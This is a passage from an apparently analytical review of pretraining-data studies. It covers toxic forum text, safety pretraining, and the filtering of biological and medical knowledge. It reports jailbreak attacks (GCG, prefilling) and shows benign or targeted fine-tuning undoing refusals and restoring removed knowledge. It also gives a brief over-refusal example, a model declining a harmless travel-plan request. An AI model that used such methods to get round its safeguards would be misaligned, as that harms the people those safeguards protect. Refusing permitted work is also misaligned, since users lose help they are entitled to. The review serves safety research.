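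The share of 4chan text hardly affected standard benchmark scores. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 51 or 52 per cent for every mixture. In a comparison at equal training length, MMLU rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan text to 32.8 with 20 per cent, then fell to 31.4 with 25 per cent. An ordinary ablation would have given developers no clear reason to include or exclude the forum posts. If developers had also measured the toxicity of the base models' output, they would have excluded the posts.

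Li and colleagues found that base models recognized toxic text better as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data grew. They showed each model four examples, then asked it a yes-or-no question about whether a Toxigen text was toxic. They found the same trend as Longpre and colleagues without fine-tuning the models.

They also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to look for the concept of toxicity inside the models. Each model had 384 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they trained a probe to tell toxic from harmless texts in Toxigen and tested it on held-out texts. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with 4chan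 text also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters more for suppression than the average does because their suppression method acts only on the heads with the most accurate probes.

They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan text and about 6 in the other.

These results show that toxicity became easier to detect from the activations, but it may not have become less entangled. A probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with many other concepts, as long as the test texts do not expose the overlap. Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only in the toy models, so the proposed mechanism still lacks a direct test in a language model.

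### Toxicity after prompting and fine-tuning

To test suppression, Li and colleagues compared the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. They sampled 3,000 prompts each from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. They used Perspective API to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much each suppression method reduced general ability.

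The table covers three ways of reducing toxicity: prompting with an added instruction to be respectful and unbiased, SFT on general instruction data, and preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Method | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
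| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. After any one of the three methods, even a short instruction, it was less toxic than the clean model.

How much the 4chan text helped depends on the method. After SFT, the two models were almost equally toxic. The 4chan-trained model improved by 12 points on Toxigen and the other by 2, mainly because the 4chan-trained model started out worse. Only the final score matters to users, and the 4chan-trained model's was lower by 1.7 points on Toxigen and 2.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. With two training runs per mixture, differences this small are weak evidence that the 4chan text helped.

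Preference training gives the strongest support for the claim. After DPO, the clean model and the model trained with 4chan text differ by more than 11 points on Toxigen and almost 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, at nearly the same loss. The benefit also appeared with other shares of 4chan text. Toxigen scores were 33.9 for the 5 per cent mixture, 26.9 for 15 per cent and 29.3 for 20 per cent, well below the clean model's 38.9. Oddly, DPO improved the clean model's RealToxicityPrompts score by only 1.5 points. The paper does not explain this, and a different set of preference data might have narrowed the gap.

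### Activation steering at equal cost

The paper relies most on activation steering, also called inference-time intervention. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it is writing and leaves its parameters as they are. Li and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. They chose the 30 attention heads whose activations best distinguished toxic from harmless text.
2. For each of these heads, they found a direction associated with toxicity.
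3. At every token the model wrote, they shifted the activations of the 30 heads away from toxicity along those directions.

They used three strengths of shift. A stronger shift suppresses more toxicity but also damages the model's other abilities more. The same strength may damage the two models by different amounts, so a fair comparison is between results with similar loss. The table lists the results in order of loss.

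| Model and strength | Loss on web text | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, weak | 2.63 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Clean, medium | 2.72 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Clean, strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 3.23 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

With weak steering, the 4chan-trained model was less toxic on both tests at almost the same loss. At a loss of about 2.85, it still did much better on Toxigen, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8, but it did worse on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 against 13.3. The clean model's slightly higher loss accounts for that second difference. Interpolating between the clean model's medium and strong settings gives a RealToxicityPrompts score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, practically a tie.

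The lowest scores in the table, 2.6 and 7.1, can't be compared with a clean-model result at equal loss. Strong steering raised the 4chan-trained model's loss by 0.61, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.8. The clean model might also have become much less toxic if Li and colleagues had steered it until its loss rose as much.

The advantage on Toxigen may be larger because the researchers also used Toxigen to find the heads that represent toxicity. If they took the steering directions from the same probes, as the paper implies, the method was better suited to that test than to RealToxicityPrompts. They also chose the 10 per cent mixture because it gave the lowest toxicity under steering, so comparisons on the same data slightly favour that mixture. At higher shares of 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the clean model.

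The paper also compares steering with two methods that keep toxic text in the corpus but label it. One adds a toxicity score to each text, and the other a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. At test time, the user asks for text with the harmless label. These models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen, and 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Both were more toxic on both tests than the 4chan-trained model under weak steering, and their loss was higher.

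A final experiment used GCG, an automated attack that searches for wording that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests with the clean model and 82 per cent with the 4chan-trained one. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The difference between the two steered models is 15 requests and could be due to chance. Strong steering also raised the loss more in the 4chan-trained model, so the models were not compared at an equal increase in loss.

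### Whether 4chan posts represent toxic text

Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic, but they did not report toxicity scores for either corpus. 4chan also differs from C4 in many other ways. Its posts are short, conversational and often political, and they have their own slang. The models trained on 4chan text also saw up to 5.6 billion more tokens than the clean model. Any of these differences could have affected the results. A control run with the same number of tokens from a harmless forum would have helped to separate their effects.

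4chan's distinctive style may make toxicity easier to suppress. If nearly all the abuse in the corpus is in forum posts, a model can avoid most of it by avoiding that style. Preference training towards the tone of a helpful assistant would then reduce toxicity even if the model had no separate concept of it. This explanation would fit the large effect of DPO, but nobody has tested it. If it is correct, the benefit might not extend to abuse written in ordinary prose.

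The toxic documents that a web filter removes look quite different from 4chan posts. In C4, Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as the average. The two studies therefore answer different questions, since Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of removing toxic documents from a web corpus, while Li and colleagues measured the effect of adding a highly abusive forum to a clean one. Neither tested whether keeping the toxic web pages makes a model easier to detoxify.

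### Problems with the automated scorer

Both studies used Perspective API to judge toxic output. Perspective was trained on people's ratings of online comments, so its scores reflect those raters' norms, and it marks some neutral text as toxic. Longpre and colleagues also used it to filter the corpus, so part of the fall in toxic output may come from models learning to avoid text that Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless uses of certain words. Their recognition tests do not have this problem, because their labels came from other sources.

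For the steered models, a low toxicity score might also come from text that is bland or makes little sense. The loss on web text is only an indirect check, since it measures how well the steered model predicts existing text, not the quality of its own answers. Human ratings of a sample of the answers would have tested both toxicity and quality better.

The scores will soon be impossible to reproduce exactly because Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically and document how heavily research came to depend on this one proprietary tool. Longpre and colleagues had already warned that its ratings might change over time without notice. Researchers who repeat either experiment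 will have to use a different scorer, and should rescore the original models' output with it to compare the results.

### Evidence from filtering medical text

None of the later work discussed here repeats Li and colleagues' experiment. The closest contrary result concerns medical rather than toxic text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a corpus and tested whether models trained on the rest could still learn to refuse medical questions. If models needed to know a subject to respond to it properly, the refusal training should have worked less well on these models.

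They fine-tuned chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The outcome depended on how they had filtered the corpus:

- When they had replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.
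- When they had left the medical tokens visible but did not train the model to predict them, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- When they had removed whole documents, the model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford argue that their success with token filtering does not contradict the findings on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxicity is harder to recognise because the words are often familiar and only their use in context is abusive, so a model that has never seen that use cannot rely on unfamiliar vocabulary to detect it.

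One of the further tests supports this explanation. The models trained with medical text filtered out could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Recognising toxicity may require similarly fine distinctions, such as between an insult and a quotation of one.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) also distinguishes knowledge from behaviour. It found that removing text about biological threats gave lasting protection against misuse, and it discusses why filtering does not seem to do the same for toxicity or for attempts to comply with harmful requests. A model needs facts to give dangerous technical help, but it can insult someone with words that remain in any ordinary corpus. Results from filtering technical knowledge are therefore a poor guide to filtering toxic text, and vice versa.

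### Testing suppression at small scale

The models in both toxicity studies were no larger than those in many ordinary ablations. Li and colleagues trained 12 of them for less than $5,000 at the price used above. Ablations of this size can detect these effects if developers test both recognition and toxic output, then test output again after trying to suppress the toxicity. Prompting requires no extra training, and it was enough to show that the more toxic base model could become the less toxic one.

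A large target model may not behave the same way. If 0.1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is toxic, the model still trains on 15 billion toxic tokens, about seven times as many as in Li and colleagues' 10 per cent mixture. A larger model can also learn rarer features and has more dimensions to keep them apart. Filtering may therefore harm recognition less as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at recognising medical text, but the difference narrowed with size. Li and colleagues say developers should determine the best share of toxic text by experiment, and do not recommend their highest share of 25 per cent.

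A clearer small-scale experiment would start from an ordinary web corpus and use arms of equal size. One arm would keep the toxic pages, and another would replace them with harmless pages of similar length and genre. A third would add 4chan posts, and a fourth would add posts from a harmless forum. After identical preference training, developers could compare the models' toxic output at similar loss on ordinary text. If only the 4chan posts produced the advantage, it would depend on that source. If the toxic web pages also helped, developers would have a reason to reconsider removing them from the corpus.

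## Training only on safe text and the behaviour of the tuned model

The strictest filtering keeps only text that a classifier rates as completely safe. In two studies, models trained only on such text complied with more harmful requests than models whose training data included text about harmful subjects. Both studies also tested alternatives to deleting text, and these worked better.

### Rewriting, refusals and tags

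Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They used both a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher of the two scores. They then tried four ways of using the harmful documents instead of deleting them:

- A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
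- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why.
- A language model turned these dialogues into educational articles about the ethics of the behaviour, which the paper calls moral education.
- The researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5 per cent of the passage's length, so that the model would associate the marker with harmful text.

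The marker also lets a method called SafeBeam steer the finished model. At each step of an answer, SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the marker. It then keeps the most probable of the rest.

### The comparison with plain filtering

Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. They gave all the models the same instruction tuning (SFT on general requests and answers), which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is benign fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on harmless data with no aim of changing safety behaviour.

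The table shows the attack success rate (the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with) after this last step. It also shows the average score on nine standard benchmarks.

| Pretraining text | Attack success | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Safe documents only | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Safe and rewritten documents | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 | not reported |
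| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |

The model trained only on safe documents complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on the full corpus. An ordinary ablation would have shown almost no difference between the two corpora.

Attack success fell by 10.2 points when the researchers added rewriting, by 8.5 when they added refusals and by 5.1 when they added moral education. The gain from moral education was the smallest of the three, although the paper says it was the largest. The researchers added the sources in a fixed order, so these figures do not show how much each would have helped alone.

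The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, also depends on the marker and SafeBeam. When the researchers introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30 per cent.

### How benign fine-tuning weakens refusals

Maini and colleagues also measured attack success at each stage of training. For the base models, they turned harmful requests into unfinished texts.

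| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

All three models looked safe after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning them on school mathematics then undid most of the safety improvement, although the data contained nothing harmful. Maini and colleagues cite evidence that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which would make its effects easy to undo.

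They call the increase in the safety-pretrained models marginal, but without SafeBeam, attack success rose from 0.7 to 23.0 per cent. Attack success returned to 88 per cent of the base model's rate in the model with standard pretraining and to 80 per cent in the safety-pretrained model. The comparison is rough because the base models were given a different test. Still, it suggests that the safety-pretrained model ended up safer mostly because its base model was safer, and only partly because its refusals were harder to remove. Developers could have seen that advantage by testing the base models, but testing only after instruction tuning would have hidden almost all of it.

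### When the safety data enters pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same datasets to study timing. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the interventions from the start, two trained on safe text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of the run and then received them, and a fourth trained on safe text throughout. Each run used 32 H100s for six to seven days, which would cost about $10,000 at the price used above.

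The paper plots attack success as curves. The following table shows which starting point gave the lowest rate, with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60 per cent | 0 per cent |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20 per cent | 0 per cent |
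| Automated attack (GCG) | little difference | 20 or 60 per cent |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. The differences were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning, where starting the interventions early gave more lasting protection. In most tests, SafeBeam worked best when the interventions were present from the beginning, as expected, since the method relies on the marker and these models had trained on it the longest.

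Models that started the interventions earlier also saw more safety data. Those that started at 0, 20 and 60 per cent of the way through training saw 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of the mixture containing the interventions, and the fourth model saw none, so the experiment cannot separate timing from amount. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were safer than the one that started at 0, despite seeing less safety data.

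That shows more is not always better. It does not show that timing matters, because there could also be a best amount. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same number of rewritten and refusal tokens, and vary only whether they came early, late or throughout in training.

### Factual knowledge, over-refusal and probes

Safe-only training may also reduce the model's factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, Sam and colleagues' models scored 12.7 with interventions from the start, 10.0 with interventions from 20 per cent, 5.8 from 60 per cent and 6.0 with none. Maini and colleagues found almost no loss on the same benchmark, where the safe-only model scored 34.6 and the model trained on all documents scored 35.2. With the rewritten text, refusals and moral education added, the score was 33.3.

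The difference between the studies is hard to explain. Sam and colleagues gave their models no example questions in the prompt, so some low scores may come from answers in the wrong format. Missing facts alone would not explain why the model that started at 60 per cent did no better than the safe-only one, despite training for 240 billion tokens on a mixture that included rewritten documents.

Safety data could also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous and found no increase in refusals. Sam and colleagues used ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. Models with earlier interventions complied slightly more often under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often but gave more helpful answers when they complied.

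Sam and colleagues also trained probes to tell safe from harmful web text using the activations in each model's last layer. Intervening earlier in pretraining made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate, and much easier if the data included the marker. The second result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the marker taught the models to predict a safety label for web text and the probes were trained to predict a very similar label. It does not show that the models were better at recognizing harmful requests.

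### Adding safety judgments to ordinary text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a perfectly safe corpus would not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful advice. They demonstrate this with an artificial world of invented drugs. Some statements go from a drug to its effect, and others go from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only statements of the second kind count as harmful, and only if the effect is dangerous, because a reader could learn from them how to hurt someone.

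A 135-million-parameter model was trained on the text that remained after all the harmful statements were removed. It could still learn that a drug causes heart failure, and it learned from the safe examples how to work backwards from an effect to a drug. Under attack, it gave the harmful answer 30.6 per cent of the time.

Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, works as follows:

1. They divide each document into segments of a few hundred tokens.
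2. A small classifier judges each segment, and they insert its verdict and a category after the segment. The model learns to predict these judgments along with the text.
3. They add judgments in the same format to the instruction-tuning examples.
4. When the finished model judges its own answer unsafe, it stops writing.

Each judgment refers to the text just before it, whereas Maini and colleagues' marker can appear before the harmful part of a passage. The method also needs no special way of choosing tokens.

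For their main experiment, Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They added the judgments in pretraining, post-training, both or neither, then tested the models with GCG on two sets of requests and with a second attack, prefilling. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with.

| Stages with safety judgments | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilling |
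|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2 | 35.7 | 64.2 |
| Pretraining only | 22.4 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| Post-training only | 4.9 | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| Both | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Including judgments in pretraining increased the protection further, but only if post-training also used judgments. The base model pretrained with judgments had an attack success rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for the standard base model, but ordinary instruction tuning removed this advantage. A developer who tested the new corpus with an unchanged post-training recipe would therefore have concluded that the judgments were useless.

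The method had little effect on general ability. The average score on six knowledge and common-sense benchmarks was 46.8, compared with 47.6 for standard pretraining. On 300 Alpaca requests, the model trained this way gave helpful answers to 96.0 per cent and the standard model to 93.7 per cent. SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released, did so for 88.7 per cent. It refused, for instance, to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare. This result is less favourable than Maini and colleagues' own finding on over-refusal. However, SafeLM seems to have differed in both its pretraining and its instruction-tuning data, so the pretraining corpus may not be the cause of its refusals.

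The model's resistance to further fine-tuning depended on who controlled the fine-tuning. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that the company providing the model could mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's data and make each answer begin with a safety judgment. The attack success rate was then 0 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without these two measures, the rates rose to 20.8 and 79.5 per cent. Anyone who can download the model can leave the measures out, so the method offers little protection against deliberate misuse of an openly released model.

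Changing the pretraining corpus worked better than adding judgments only in post-training at all four model sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, among the models with judgments only in post-training, the larger ones were much better at recognizing unsafe text, so the benefit of changing the pretraining corpus might be smaller in a large target model.

### Whether a model must know harmful text to refuse it

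Maini and colleagues suggest that the safe-only model did badly because it was never trained on unsafe text and so could not learn how to respond to it. This fits the earlier finding that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity. Other explanations also fit much of the evidence.

Sam and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence on the question. They trained their safe-only model without text on harmful subjects or the added refusal dialogues, but trained the other three models on both. The lack of refusal examples could explain why the safe-only model was the least safe base model. They also didn't train a model on unfiltered text, so they showed that the interventions help but not that removing harmful text does damage.

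Maini and colleagues also trained a model on unfiltered text, again without adding refusals in pretraining, and its attack success rate was 5 points lower than the safe-only model's. Missing refusal dialogues cannot easily explain that gap, but chance differences between the two training runs might. The filter also removed some safe text, because the researchers designed it to catch as much unsafe material as possible and it often gave safe documents a score above 0. The safe-only model may therefore have been trained on less text about crime, war or medicine, including responsible discussions of them.

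Rewriting helped before the researchers added any refusal dialogues, so its benefit is better evidence that exposure to harmful subjects helps. But the rewritten documents also contain warnings and explain why a subject is sensitive, so the model may have learned a cautious manner from them rather than a better understanding of harm.

In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, hiding medical tokens did not stop a model from learning to refuse health questions, which suggests that a model does not always need knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. But unfamiliar vocabulary may have made those refusals easy to learn, and many harmful requests use only ordinary words.

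Researchers could separate these explanations with four training arms of equal size, using safe or unfiltered text, each with or without refusal dialogues. The dialogues would have to show refusals for harmless reasons, such as missing information, because dialogues about harmful requests would bring the removed subjects back into the safe corpus. If adding refusals made the models trained on the two corpora equally safe, the lack of refusal examples would be the better explanation. If the model trained on the safe corpus were still less safe, the missing text would be the more likely cause.

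The models in these studies are small enough for ordinary ablations, and the extra tests cost little once the models exist. Sam and colleagues report that fine-tuning took less than four hours on about four H100s, which would cost at most about $32 at the price used above, and that evaluation took less than an hour on a single smaller processor.

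## Removing dangerous knowledge and resistance to further training

Training only on safe text made models comply with more harmful requests, but filtering can work well for keeping a model from learning one dangerous subject. General benchmarks and refusal tests barely show this benefit. It appears when someone trains the finished model further to restore that knowledge, which anyone who can download the model can try.

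### What refusal tests leave out

A model gives dangerous help only if it complies with the request and knows the answer:

$$P(\text{dangerous help}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies}).$$

Refusal training lowers the first factor, the model's tendency, while removing the subject from the corpus lowers the second, its ability.

Suppose one model is trained on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with a dangerous subject filtered out. Both have the same MMLU score and refuse 98 per cent of requests about the subject. When they comply, the full-corpus model is right 60 per cent of the time and the filtered model 5 per cent. They therefore give dangerous help on 1.2 and 0.1 per cent of requests, so both look safe. If harmless fine-tuning then weakens the refusals until both models comply half the time, those rates rise to 30 and 2.5 per cent. An attacker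 who wants more help from the filtered model has to teach it the subject.

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a model withstands before a removed or suppressed ability returns. Researchers often measure it as the number of tokens or steps needed to bring the model up to the level of one trained on the unfiltered corpus. Safeguards added after pretraining tend to have low tamper resistance because they leave most of the ability in place. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

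### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

A team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters for *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted the models to lack knowledge useful for biological attacks. As a safer substitute for such knowledge, they used published biology that experts consider related to these threats but harmless in itself. The full filter has three steps:

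1. A language model listed specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the substitute subjects. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searched every document for these terms and passed those with fewer than two. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents went through at this point.
3. A small classifier judged the rest, and the team removed those that scored above a threshold.

The strong filter removes every document with two or more terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in the closing phase. The weak filter works the same way in the main phase but uses the classifier in the closing phase, where it removed 5.0 per cent. Even using the classifier in both phases would have added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

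The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. In one test, the term list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of those it flagged were relevant. Another version of the filter used a much higher classifier threshold, which cut the share removed from pretraining to 0.9 per cent. The main filters may therefore also have removed harmless, rare knowledge of biology, which general benchmarks barely cover.

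Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The team measured the dangerous ability with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on the substitute subjects. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which they never showed the model the choices together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each one.

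| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, separate answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

With separate answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general scores hardly changed, apart from a 7-point rise on one reading test that accounts for nearly all of the weak filter's higher average. To check whether the filtered models did badly on WMDP-Bio because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap remained.

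### Comparison with safeguards added after pretraining

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model so that text on a forbidden subject no longer produces the usual activations. They also tried a stronger version that trains the model against simulated attacks on its activations.

Before any further training, these safeguards looked about as good as filtering. They did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the separate answers, and their effects on general ability were similarly small. A developer who stopped testing there would probably have chosen circuit breaking because it needs no new pretraining run.

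When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological threats, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The team then trained the models directly on the substitute subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with only post-training safeguards. Earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

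The attack used only about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, which *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Good text may be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would require more expertise. It is unknown how much an attack depends on the quality of its text. A better attack might have recovered more knowledge.

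The team tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about the subject. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions. Even false biology may have helped the models guess by making them more familiar with the vocabulary.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, the team had a language model write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The same would apply to a filtered model that can search the web.

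Circuit breaking also made the models worse at using text containing dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against some attacks better than either method alone. However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

*Deep Ignorance* argues that a model adds little if its user could have found the passage without it. This argument holds less well if the passage is hard to understand and the model can explain it. The model's ability to use dangerous material it is given is a weakness, but it could be useful for models that stay on a company's own servers, since the company could give sensitive reference material only to users it trusts.

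### Filtering single tokens

Dangerous or unwanted knowledge is often scattered through documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford chose to remove medical knowledge because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They treated biology as the most closely related subject that the model should keep. About 77 per cent of the documents in their corpus contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text behind.

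They labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can often describe in words. They picked out about 600 medical features of an existing model and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then added neighbouring tokens with weaker signals, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be labelled as a whole. This was too slow for an entire corpus, so they trained a much smaller classifier on the labels and used it for the filtering.

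They pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with the same three filters as in their refusal tests: hiding medical tokens, excluding them from the loss, and removing whole documents. Under all three methods, the largest models scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Performance in other subjects fell little, apart from a small drop in biology with token filtering.

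For their main measure, they took a filtered model's loss on medical text and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}.$$

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, reaching about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for hiding tokens at 1.8 billion parameters. Compute in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured range.

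The slowdown concerns pretraining. To measure how quickly an attacker could restore the knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on the forbidden subject towards a random direction. At the largest model size, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after excluding tokens from the loss, and 13 times as many after hiding them.

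Before the attack, RMU looked by far the strongest, with a medical loss three times that of the model with hidden tokens. It lost most of this advantage within the first few steps of the attack. A high loss on the forbidden subject is therefore poor evidence of tamper resistance.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering gives the model no training signal from the removed documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of those documents to train the model against the subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, 20 per cent of the corpus, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that trained the model to assign lower probability to text from the most medical quarter of the removed material. This adds about 2 per cent to the compute and uses some extra memory.

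The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The RMU column shows the results of applying RMU to the filtered model, so it combines the two methods.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering and RMU | Token filtering | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
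| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the smallest model, relearning took 3 times as much training with suppression as with document filtering alone, and in the largest it took 20 times as much. The loss on general text stayed within 0.04 of the unfiltered model's. Performance on biology declined more, as it does under filtering.

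Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting. For the largest size, they also used weaker suppression and stricter token filtering to keep general performance comparable, so the last row is not an exact continuation of the others. All the models eventually reached the unfiltered loss. Even 2.09 million tokens is 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model.

These token counts are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Document filtering withstood that attack on a model of 6.9 billion parameters, but failed here after about 100,000 tokens. The two studies used different tests. A model can considerably lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas the questions in WMDP-Bio require particular facts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also larger and trained for much longer, and their filter had a narrower target. Relearning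 token counts are comparable only when the test and the attack are the same, and neither team ran the other's test on its own models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

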